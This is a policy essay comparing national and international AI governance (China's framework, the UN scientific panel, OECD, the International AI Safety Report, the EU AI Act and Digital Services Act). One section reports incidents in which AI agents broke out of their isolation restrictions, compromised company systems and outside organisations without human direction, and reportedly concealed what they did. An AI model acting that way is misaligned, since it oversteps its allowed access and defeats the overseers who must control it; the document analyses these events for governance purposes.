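China has the second-largest share of the world's known AI computing power but depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips. Since 2017, its government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, listed foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a risk to AI's supply chain.

A national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025, with the national computer emergency response centre. This version puts more emphasis on harm that spreads beyond a particular system or user. It separates risks within the technology from risks in its use, and adds a category for indirect or "derivative" effects. These include falling demand for some kinds of labour, pressure on energy and other resources, emotional dependence on chatbots that imitate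 people, and damage to education and independent thinking. The framework also covers loss of human control. It covers more of the structural agenda than the American plan does.

The framework describes a wide range of harms and matches them with countermeasures, but it doesn't estimate how large the harms are or trace how competition between companies, provinces or countries might produce them. It does more than mention the harms but stops short of analyzing them. It is also guidance, so it doesn't directly impose legal duties on companies.

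China does have binding rules on some of the same subjects. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed rules under which the makers of companion chatbots would have to watch for signs of emotional dependence and step in. These duties apply to services that the state can identify and inspect. The framework has no equivalent for job losses, which come from thousands of employers' separate decisions. It also contains no challenge to the official policy, announced in August 2025, of spreading AI through almost every part of the economy.

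### Comparing strategies systematically

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a more disciplined way to judge strategies than choosing passages from them, since another reader could choose different ones. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as a comparison. For each one, it assesses a whole collection of official documents, because focusing on the best-known strategy can hide strengths and gaps in the others.

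Under the criteria, the assessor judges whether the documents deal with serious AI risks, whether the responsible institutions could carry out their commitments, how much of an AI system's life the rules cover, and what protection people have. Public benefit and responsible innovation form a separate part of the assessment. Each smaller question has "ordered anchors", which are written descriptions of what earns each score. On an invented scale, for example, a policy might get 0 for ignoring job losses, 1 for mentioning them, 2 for giving a ministry responsibility and 3 for adding a budget and a deadline. The assessor must cite the provision behind every score and record what evidence is missing. The policy information runs to 15 August 2026, before the White House accord.

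This makes disagreements easier to settle, because a critic can point to the exact provision and argue about which description it matches. It also separates how binding a policy is from how detailed it is. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. A voluntary framework can explain what companies should do in more detail than a statute, even though companies are free to ignore it.

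Prabhakar and colleagues chose the eight jurisdictions for their differences, so the results can't show what governments in general do. None of the eight is in Africa or Latin America, where dependence is often most severe. The framework assesses what governments have written down and doesn't try to measure enforcement or results. A country might score well on every criterion without considering how a rival will react to its subsidies. The framework works well for checking whether a strategy assigns responsibility for known risks, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the strategy creates new ones.

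Simpler methods also have problems. AGORA, run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, labels AI policies by the risks, applications and governance methods they cover. Researchers can use the labels to search many documents, but a label for labour displacement would apply equally whether a document gave the subject a single sentence or funded a research unit on it. AGORA also marks its labels for the American plan as awaiting review by a second editor.

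### Whether these strategies feed the race

Much of this looks to a structural analyst like another round of Kilian's race loop. The Action Plan would extend existing chip restrictions to the components of chipmaking machines, and could use tariffs to penalize allies that supply what America withholds. The American and Chinese governments both understand that their position depends on what the other does, but each mainly considers the danger to itself.

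The strategists' main answer is that the race will continue whether or not their country takes part. If the United States slowed down alone, China might catch up, and a less careful developer might set the pace. This answer is much stronger against restraint by one country than against an agreement between several. It also depends on how close the rivals are. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. A 90-day review could use up all of a three-month lead, but would leave five months of an eight-month one. A 30-day review would leave at least two months of either lead.

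Even those figures exaggerate how much harm caution does. The government's early access delays a model's release, but the company can continue its research in the meantime. The loss is mainly commercial, though the company also misses whatever it would have learned from its customers during those weeks. Trump's objection to the longer review therefore makes more sense as a defence of American sales than of America's technical lead.

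Strategists can also argue that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. The Action Plan acknowledges that people poorly understand how the most advanced systems work internally, and it proposes research on interpreting and controlling them. An American developer with a six-month lead could spend two months on such work and still be ahead. But a lead only improves safety if the developer is willing to give up part of it for this work instead of using all of it to build the next model, and the plan contains no rule for when a company should do so.

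The answer is different for smaller countries. Britain, India and the African Union's members can't win the AI race and could hardly stop it by staying out. They want enough capacity to refuse a bad contract or check a supplier's claims, which does little to alarm other countries. More suppliers would also spread power more widely, as many structural analysts would like. Open models are an attractive way to gain this capacity faster. The White House recommends them to start-ups that don't want to depend on "a closed model provider", and a poor country could adapt one to its own languages. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so a country may have to accept more of that risk to reduce its dependence on suppliers.

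Independence could also make agreement harder. Davidson is optimistic about coordinating AI development partly because few states and companies are in the lead. If a dozen countries build their own advanced systems to avoid coercion, a future treaty would need a dozen signatures instead of two or three. Governments could reduce this problem by sharing computing facilities and expert evaluators, as Clifford and the African Union both suggest for some purposes. Several countries could then inspect AI without each racing to build it.

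## What international assessments have taken up

Few countries can afford their own AI testers, let alone economists and political scientists to study how AI is changing their institutions. Most rely on international bodies that review the research and publish their findings. Since 2024 these bodies have named almost every structural risk described so far. They have examined the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries fairly closely, but have put much less work into whether competition makes developers careless.

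### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with members from government, business, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), sorts risks into four groups by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. For example, a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user threatens an individual, while a flood of false news threatens politics and society. The report places concentrated power and technological dependence under the economy.

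A government can use this scheme without first settling what caused a harm. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, parents on low incomes were clearly vulnerable, even if people disagree about whether the scandal was an accident. The scheme also draws attention to people who have no say in how companies build AI.

However, knowing who suffers doesn't tell a government what to do. A family that loses its money to a fraudster using AI and a family that loses its income because every employer in town automated the same job are both victims, but the first needs the police and the second needs a labour policy. A structural analysis would have to go beyond sorting risks by who suffers, but the advisory body mostly listed concentrated power and dependence without analysing them.

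The advisory body also polled 348 experts from 68 countries in 2024. About three-quarters were concerned that AI would worsen inequality, for instance by concentrating wealth and power. The poll shows that experts take this risk seriously, but it is not evidence of how AI would increase inequality.

The advisory body analysed governance more thoroughly. It used its count of the countries outside the main AI initiatives to argue for a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue open to every member state. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The report therefore did more to change institutions than most detailed papers on structural risks, even though it barely analysed those risks.

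### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They promise not to take instructions from any government, and they write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments do not have to approve the panel's findings, whereas they approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This gives the AI panel's members more freedom, but governments may also find it easier to ignore conclusions they never agreed to.

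The panel describes its members' fields as core technical AI, applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and policy, ethics and impact. Most are computer scientists or engineers. The exceptions include Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist who studies children's lives online; and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. This partly achieves the mixed panel that Jedlička wanted. But no member is best known for research on arms races or competition between companies, which may help explain why the panel covers some topics better than others.

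The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had three months to produce its *Preliminary Report*, which came out on 1 July. It held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. The report represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point.

### Which structural claims rest on data

The best-supported structural claim in the United Nations report is that a few companies and countries control the most advanced AI. The panel cites market data for each step of the supply chain, including several steps where one company has at least 80% of the world market. It also cites a count showing that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. It reasonably concludes from this that private companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

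The panel offers weaker evidence for what this concentration might cause. It cites a study of computer vision research to show that AI encourages surveillance, and a UN human rights report on the threat to privacy. It then adds "possible regulatory capture and lack of accountability" without a source. Later it warns that concentrated computing power creates a risk of authoritarianism, citing "Technofascism", an article by panel member Coeckelbergh, and Yanis Varoufakis's book *Technofeudalism*. Both works make arguments about power rather than measuring it. In the executive summary, the warning becomes a statement that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture".

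This might well be true, since a government that wanted to watch its citizens would find it easier if it had to pressure only three companies. But the panel doesn't examine how this would happen or what would prevent it, such as courts or companies' fear of losing foreign customers. A finance ministry could use the market figures as they stand, but a constitutional court would need much more than the warning.

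The panel claims that the global South is more exposed to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage, but the only source it cites is a dataset of stereotypes in several languages, which is an odd choice. The panel has better evidence elsewhere, including research showing that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

The panel discusses the race between developers in only one sentence of the chapter on security, writing that shared standards could avoid "the race to the bottom arising from pure competition between corporations and countries". It cites nothing for this, and the chapter's key points don't mention it. Yet the same chapter describes a case worth examining. In spring 2026, developers of AI models that were very good at finding software flaws gave access only to selected organisations. This seems to count against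 a simple race to the bottom, because the companies held back products they could have sold. But restricting access might also have been good business, if it impressed large customers. An analysis of the race would try to find out whether caution or commercial interest mattered more.

The panel handles another feedback loop more carefully. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which could help them build better AI sooner. The panel gives a source for the figure and attributes the prediction of faster progress to "some forecasters", so readers can tell the data from the forecast.

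The panel's clearest sociotechnical claim, in the chapter on governance, is that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. The panel cites research on the reliability of AI agents to support this. It also counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure their real-world effects. It offers no evidence for its suggestion that a UN platform is a promising place for governments and developers to talk, and it is not an impartial judge of this because the UN created it.

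The panel closes by listing gaps in the evidence. It can't yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, which governance instruments work, or how millions of private conversations with chatbots add up to a change in society. The list gives only examples, but competition and safety are missing both from it and from the topics the panel names for future briefs. The panel therefore asserts that there is a race to the bottom without marking it as something that needs research.

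Some officials have oversold the result. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the panel's secretariat. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, he said at the launch that AI's unequal benefits, and the dependence that can come with them, were now "independently verified". The panel's job is to bring together other people's research, and it could hardly have verified all of it in three months.

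### The evidence dilemma

The panel's most useful contribution to structural analysis may be its account of why evidence arrives late. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. The first International AI Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025, and the panel adopted the term.

The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. The United Nations report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose a ministry commissions a two-year study of how AI agents affect its staff. At that rate, the agents on sale when the study is published could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as the agents in the study could, so the ministry couldn't assume that the findings still held.

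A government can act on an AI risk too early or too late. If most of a country's banks are starting to use the same AI model to decide who gets a loan, a regulator could limit how many banks rely on one model, which would cost the banks money and might turn out to be unnecessary. The regulator could instead wait for proof that the shared model is dangerous, but that proof might be a large number of bad loans. By then the banks may also have dismissed their loan officers and rebuilt their software, so the same limit would cost far more.

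The evidence dilemma is largely a faster version of a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology has become too embedded to change easily.

Evidence about structural risks is harder to get in advance than evidence about dangerous capabilities. An evaluator can test a model's hacking skills in a laboratory before release. Such tests can't show whether voters will stop trusting the news or whether a competitor's launch will shorten next year's tests, and most of the evidence on those questions will appear only after society has changed.

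According to the panel, government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Some of the delay therefore occurs because developers already have evidence that governments lack. A disclosure rule could fix this much faster than new research could.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends building harder and more realistic tests, studying what goes on inside models, and monitoring AI after its release. Only the monitoring would reveal much about structure, and only if people recorded more than the failures themselves. A database of AI incidents could help a structural analyst if each entry noted how long the developer had tested the system and whether it had brought the launch forward.

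Bengio's first report described two further responses. A government can decide in advance which warning signs will trigger action, or require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release. Requiring evidence works for a product with an identifiable maker, but a government cannot ask one company to prove that a whole market is safe.

Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the panel's report, though the panel is not allowed to give such advice. The dilemma alone doesn't prove him right, because it gives equal weight to the risk of acting on poor evidence. The choice should depend on what each measure costs and whether a government can reverse it. Collecting developers' testing times is cheap, and a government could stop at any point. Breaking up an AI company is expensive and hard to undo, so it needs a stronger case.

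### An official account of one incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further into sociotechnical analysis in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief it published in September 2026 on a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Between May and July, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

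The panel used disclosures from both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Bengio summarised its explanation in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026): loss of control requires a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and all three were present. Finding all three requires examining both the model, which had the goal and the ability, and the network, which allowed the model to act on them.

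The panel draws two lessons. The immediate one is that OpenAI lacked basic cybersecurity practices, which it could remedy with familiar methods. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they are doing. If that happens, better security might not work for long. The panel wants assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it", which is very close to what Leveson and Dobbe have argued.

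The brief also makes the structural point that failures can cross company and national borders, and that no organisation or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle this problem, but makes no recommendations. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and the panel warns that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

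Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the advisory body that proposed the panel. The critics object to phrases that make agents sound like culprits, including a passage in which agents "willingly" give up a reward for the good of the group. They think the brief sets aside who built the system and what incentives the builders had to secure it.

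They have a good point about incentives. A hazard analysis like the one of the Dutch scandal ends by explaining why a reasonable person made an unsafe decision. The panel's press release reports that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity but doesn't explain why. The reason could have been a deadline, a shortage of security staff or misplaced trust in earlier tests, and each would need a different remedy.

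Tucker and colleagues go too far when they write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI had built restrictions to keep its agents apart and off the open internet, and the agents got round them. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak rules, which is similar to the panel's account of how training can reward the wrong behaviour. The brief also states, as the critics acknowledge, that the agents' conduct follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The two sides therefore disagree less about what happened than about whom an official report should name first.

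### Does the panel's definition leave people out?

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) had already made the same complaint about the panel in July. It traced how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023. The EU restored the reference to design in its own definition in 2024. The panel then described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

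Eryk Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI look as if it came from nowhere, and that policies based on the wording will let AI's makers escape responsibility. He also blames Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks directs attention to what a system can do and away from the people who built it.

The panel does name those people elsewhere. Salvaggio quotes a passage that identifies "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm. He calls it sensible but thinks much of the report undermines it. Several other passages support it, however. The United Nations report says that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It argues that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and cites a study in which additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive. It also refers to the "decisive role" that developers play in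 safety.

Other sentences are closer to what Salvaggio describes. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, meaning that they flatter and agree with their users. Chatbots become sycophantic because of how companies train them, and a company that rewards answers its users like should expect flattery. The panel would have made the responsibility clearer by writing that developers trained chatbots in a way that produced sycophancy.

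The criticism is weaker when applied to the definition. A definition has to settle what counts as AI, which it can do without assigning blame. Laws define a car without mentioning its manufacturer, and the manufacturer is still liable for faulty brakes. The OECD also had a practical reason to drop "human-defined". A system can learn objectives that nobody wrote down, and under the old wording a company might have argued that such a system wasn't AI. Salvaggio's prediction about future policy would be more convincing with an example of a law that freed a developer from liability because of this kind of wording.

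### What the International AI Safety Report dropped

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, defines systemic risks differently from the EU and has changed which ones it covers. The first edition, in January 2025, had sections on six: labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The 2026 edition kept only the section on labour markets and added one on human autonomy.

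The main reason is that the 2026 edition has a narrower scope. It concentrates on what it calls "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and leaves broader subjects to other assessments, including the UN panel's. Changes in the technology also affected priorities. When asked at a summit session in February 2026 what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rise of agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

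The chapter on human autonomy is a sensible addition. It covers whether people who rely on AI lose skills, accept its mistakes too readily or become attached to chatbots. Testing the model alone can't detect these effects. They matter to structural analysts too, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on whether people can still judge what AI produces for them.

The division of labour with the UN has mostly worked. The panel covers concentration, the environment, privacy and the research divide, though it mentions copyright only in passing. But the risk of simultaneous failures has nearly disappeared. The 2025 edition explained that a single flaw could disrupt hospitals, banks and other critical services at the same moment if they all depend on a few AI models. The United Nations report discusses concentration mainly as a source of high prices, dependence and political power, and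 mentions its effect on reliability in only part of a sentence. The older report would therefore be more useful to the hypothetical regulator of banks that share a lending model.

Both editions discuss the race between developers as a pressure that makes other risks harder to manage, rather than as a systemic risk of its own. This is accurate but incomplete, because the race never gets a full review of the evidence and of what has changed since the previous edition, as labour markets do.

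The UN panel and the international report also overlap too much for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. Bengio leads the international report and helps to lead the panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the report, including for the evidence dilemma. When both reach the same conclusion, a government should count it as one assessment.

### The OECD names the race

The OECD has addressed competition between AI developers most directly. In November 2024 its expert group on AI futures published *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, which lists ten priority risks. One is that races to develop and deploy AI will cause harm because developers invest too little in safety. Others include concentrated power, greater inequality, and institutions that can't keep up with the technology. The list also includes more familiar dangers,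 such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and accidents in critical systems.

The expert group matched the risks it identified with policy priorities, including reducing harmful race dynamics and reducing excessive concentrations of power. The list was based on experts' judgement about what mattered most, and the group did not measure how far competition had already reduced spending on safety.

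The OECD has since done the most work on concentration. Its 2025 paper on competition in AI infrastructure examined the markets for chips and cloud computing, and the UN panel took its supply chain figures from that paper. In this way, one international body can identify a risk and commission economic research on it, and another can pass the results to governments that would not have read the original paper.

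The race between AI companies has had less attention. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI, based on a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. Companies answer questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary, and a company could answer every question honestly without revealing whether it had shortened its testing in response to a rival's launch.

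In the same month, the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents. Like aviation's shared reports of near misses, the format makes failures easier to compare, but it would help with the race only if investigators also recorded the pressures that came before a failure. In 2026 the OECD added scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and guidance on how companies should check for harm in their AI businesses and supply chains. Each could support structural analysis, but none was designed to test the expert group's claim about races.

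### How far each document goes

None of these documents can impose a duty by itself, so the last column of the table records what followed from each one.

| Document | Analyses | Only mentions | Duty or action that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) | Which countries have no part in AI governance | Concentrated power and technological dependence | The General Assembly created a panel with a duty to assess AI's risks |
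| OECD list of priority risks (2024) | Little by itself, though a 2025 OECD paper analyses market concentration | Races that leave too little investment in safety | No binding duty, but some companies report voluntarily |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Labour markets, the research divide, concentration and single points of failure | Competition, as an obstacle to managing other risks | No direct duty |
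| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Labour markets and human autonomy | Competition, again as an obstacle | No direct duty |
| United Nations preliminary report (2026) | How concentrated AI is and who depends on whom | The race to the bottom and authoritarian capture | No direct duty |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI incident brief (2026) | How agents' goals, abilities and surroundings combined | The corporate choices behind the incident | No direct duty |

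## Who the law makes responsible

None of those international bodies can order a company to do anything. That takes a law, which has to name someone who can change the outcome and give an authority a way to tell whether they tried. Both are hard to do for structural risks because, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, no single party could reduce them much by behaving better. The European Union has tried hardest to work around this problem, with one law on AI and another on large online platforms. The best-known American and Council of Europe methods are voluntary.

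### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the definition. The risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

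Almost any structural harm could count as harm to society as a whole, but many don't meet the condition about capabilities. Suppose thousands of employers use AI to sort job applications, and it gives lower scores to people with foreign names. If a cheap three-year-old model is as biased as the newest one, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, however many people it harms.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass this threshold in about 29 days. The amount of computing is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, for example if many businesses use it.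 *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, treats market impact due to reach as a separate ground. A model's popularity can therefore bring its provider under the rules, although the definition still limits which risks the provider must assess.

The provider has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Each duty concerns one company and its own models, so none makes anyone responsible for finding out whether several providers, each watching the others, are all testing less than they did last year.

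### A short list and a long one

The Act does not specify which systemic risks to look for. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies them in its chapter on safety and security, which independent experts drafted over nine months. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Most of the leading Western developers signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

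The appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, name four risks that a signatory must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

A longer list gives examples that signatories have to consider. It includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Most of the society-wide harms in the international assessments therefore appear somewhere in the Code, but they have to pass a test that the four specified risks skip. The process runs like this:

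1. The provider lists the risks that its model might pose, drawing on the Code's examples.
2. It checks each one against the Act's definition, including whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. For each risk that passes, it writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the danger.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

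Step 2 would probably exclude the biased hiring software, but job losses might pass it. Suppose a new model is the first to do most of a junior lawyer's work. The threat to economic security comes from the new capability, and law firms across Europe could adopt the model within months. But at step 4 the provider would have to find a safeguard. If it made the model refuse legal work, the firms could wait for a competitor's model, and the junior lawyers would lose their jobs slightly later. The Code could oblige the provider to analyse this risk, but only a government could do much about it.

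The company that assesses the risk of concentrated power may be the one gaining that power. It would then have to conclude that its own success was a danger and tell the regulator.

The Code is more convincing as sociotechnical analysis. Its list of possible causes of systemic risk includes how a provider releases a model, how many people use it, how closely humans supervise it and how vulnerable the affected surroundings are. Under the Code, companies should also set incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks, which addresses some of the pressures inside an organisation that Barkett and colleagues describe. The list of causes omits pressure from competitors.

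### The argument during drafting

The lists were controversial from the start. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, warned that work on the drafters' preferred categories would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence. The company also objected to assessing models without regard to where people use them, as Weidinger and colleagues might have done.

Early drafts called the second group of risks "additional". The third draft, in March 2025, called them "optional", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, quotes the drafters' reason, which was that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, including those on data protection and online platforms, would deal better with these risks.

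CDT found gaps in each of those laws. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply to finished systems rather than to the models inside them. A company that sells hiring software has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the software's design or by giving customers technical information. If the bias comes from a model it rents from someone else, the company may be able to do little about it, and the model's provider may have no duty to do anything. Someone could also build the same model into a product that falls outside the high-risk rules. The EU has since postponed most of those rules beyond their original date of August 2026.

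The high-risk rules were a natural place for structural analysis. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), an analysis of the draft law, listed structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks and cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe, so the term had reached legal scholarship before the law was finished. But the rules require companies to manage only the risks they can fix by redesigning their products, which leaves out most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk.

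CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, objected that the third draft also made it voluntary to address child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected too, saying they had never meant it to be optional to address risks to rights and democracy. Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, also titled *EU AI Act*, argued that the mandatory list would shut out smaller developers, a problem that a longer list would presumably have made worse.

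The final text no longer calls the second list optional and requires signatories to draw on it at step 1. It keeps the filter at step 2, and the drafters had a good legal reason, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" come from the Act, which a voluntary code can't change. CDT has a stronger argument when it says that some social harms do depend on capability. It cites research finding that larger models could be more biased against African American English, even though they were better at processing the dialect. A provider would have to test for that kind of bias before it could fairly decide that the risk fell outside the definition.

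### Enforcement begins with questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests.

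That summer's incidents gave the requests some urgency. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

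Constantin (2026) adds in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found these insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. These subjects are sensible, and the last is partly sociotechnical, but none would show whether a competitor's launch had led a company to shorten its tests.

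The inquiry has also exposed a gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. If it doesn't, a developer could cause one of the worst AI incidents of the year without breaking its duties as a provider. The Code commits signatories to assess risks during development as well as after release, but a company can argue that it never agreed to more than the Act requires.

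Staff numbers are another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute copy of the chapter, they also warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They proposed a foresight unit to do this and a reporting channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool, which could matter a great deal because an employee is well placed to know if a deadline cut a test short.

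### What large platforms have to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to address structural risk. Since 2023 it has applied to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, these companies must assess four groups of harm: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children, well-being and victims of gender-based violence. They must consider how their own recommendation algorithms, advertising and moderation contribute, and take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. They must also pay for an independent audit each year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

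The duty applies regardless of how capable the algorithm is, so a simple one that keeps showing teenagers videos about dieting counts just as much as a sophisticated one. The duty also makes sense under the one-party test, at least for the very largest services, because a video platform with 150 million European users can affect public debate on its own by changing what it recommends before an election.

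The first 19 services had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023, but the public saw reports and audits only in November 2024. The reports described safeguards at length but seldom gave outsiders enough data to tell whether the safeguards worked. An early analysis cited by CDT found that platforms concentrated on user posts and neglected risks from the design of their own services. Companies may prefer this focus because they can blame users for harmful posts but are themselves responsible for their algorithms.

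The audits were less useful than they could have been. Large accounting firms carried out most of them, and the law set no standard for judging whether a risk assessment was good. Some auditors tested a company against its own interpretation of a vague term, and some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution was understandable, but it left the public with the least information about the most contested questions.

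The best evidence that the duty can change behaviour comes from a dispute over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. TikTok launched the scheme in France and Spain in April 2024 without first giving the Commission an assessment of whether it might be addictive. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. This counts as action on the scale of uptake, and it took less than four months. But the case was unusually easy, because the feature was new, separate from the main app and mattered little to TikTok's income.

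Judging an assessment takes longer when the product is already established. In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that the shopping site Temu had based its assessment of the risk of illegal products on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling and automatic playback might harm users' well-being. Both findings concern the quality of the analysis, and without such scrutiny the duty to assess risk might become a paperwork exercise. Yet the Commission imposed the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, for breaches that are simpler to prove than a weak assessment of harm to democracy: misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers.

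A duty on each platform to assess its own risks can miss how false stories about an election spread between platforms. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the Commission opened proceedings over how TikTok had managed election risks. But a false story may start on a small messaging service, spread through a large video platform and end up on television, and each large platform assesses only its own part of that route. National regulators and the Commission now publish a yearly overview of the main risks across platforms, and they are better placed than any company to notice this kind of spread.

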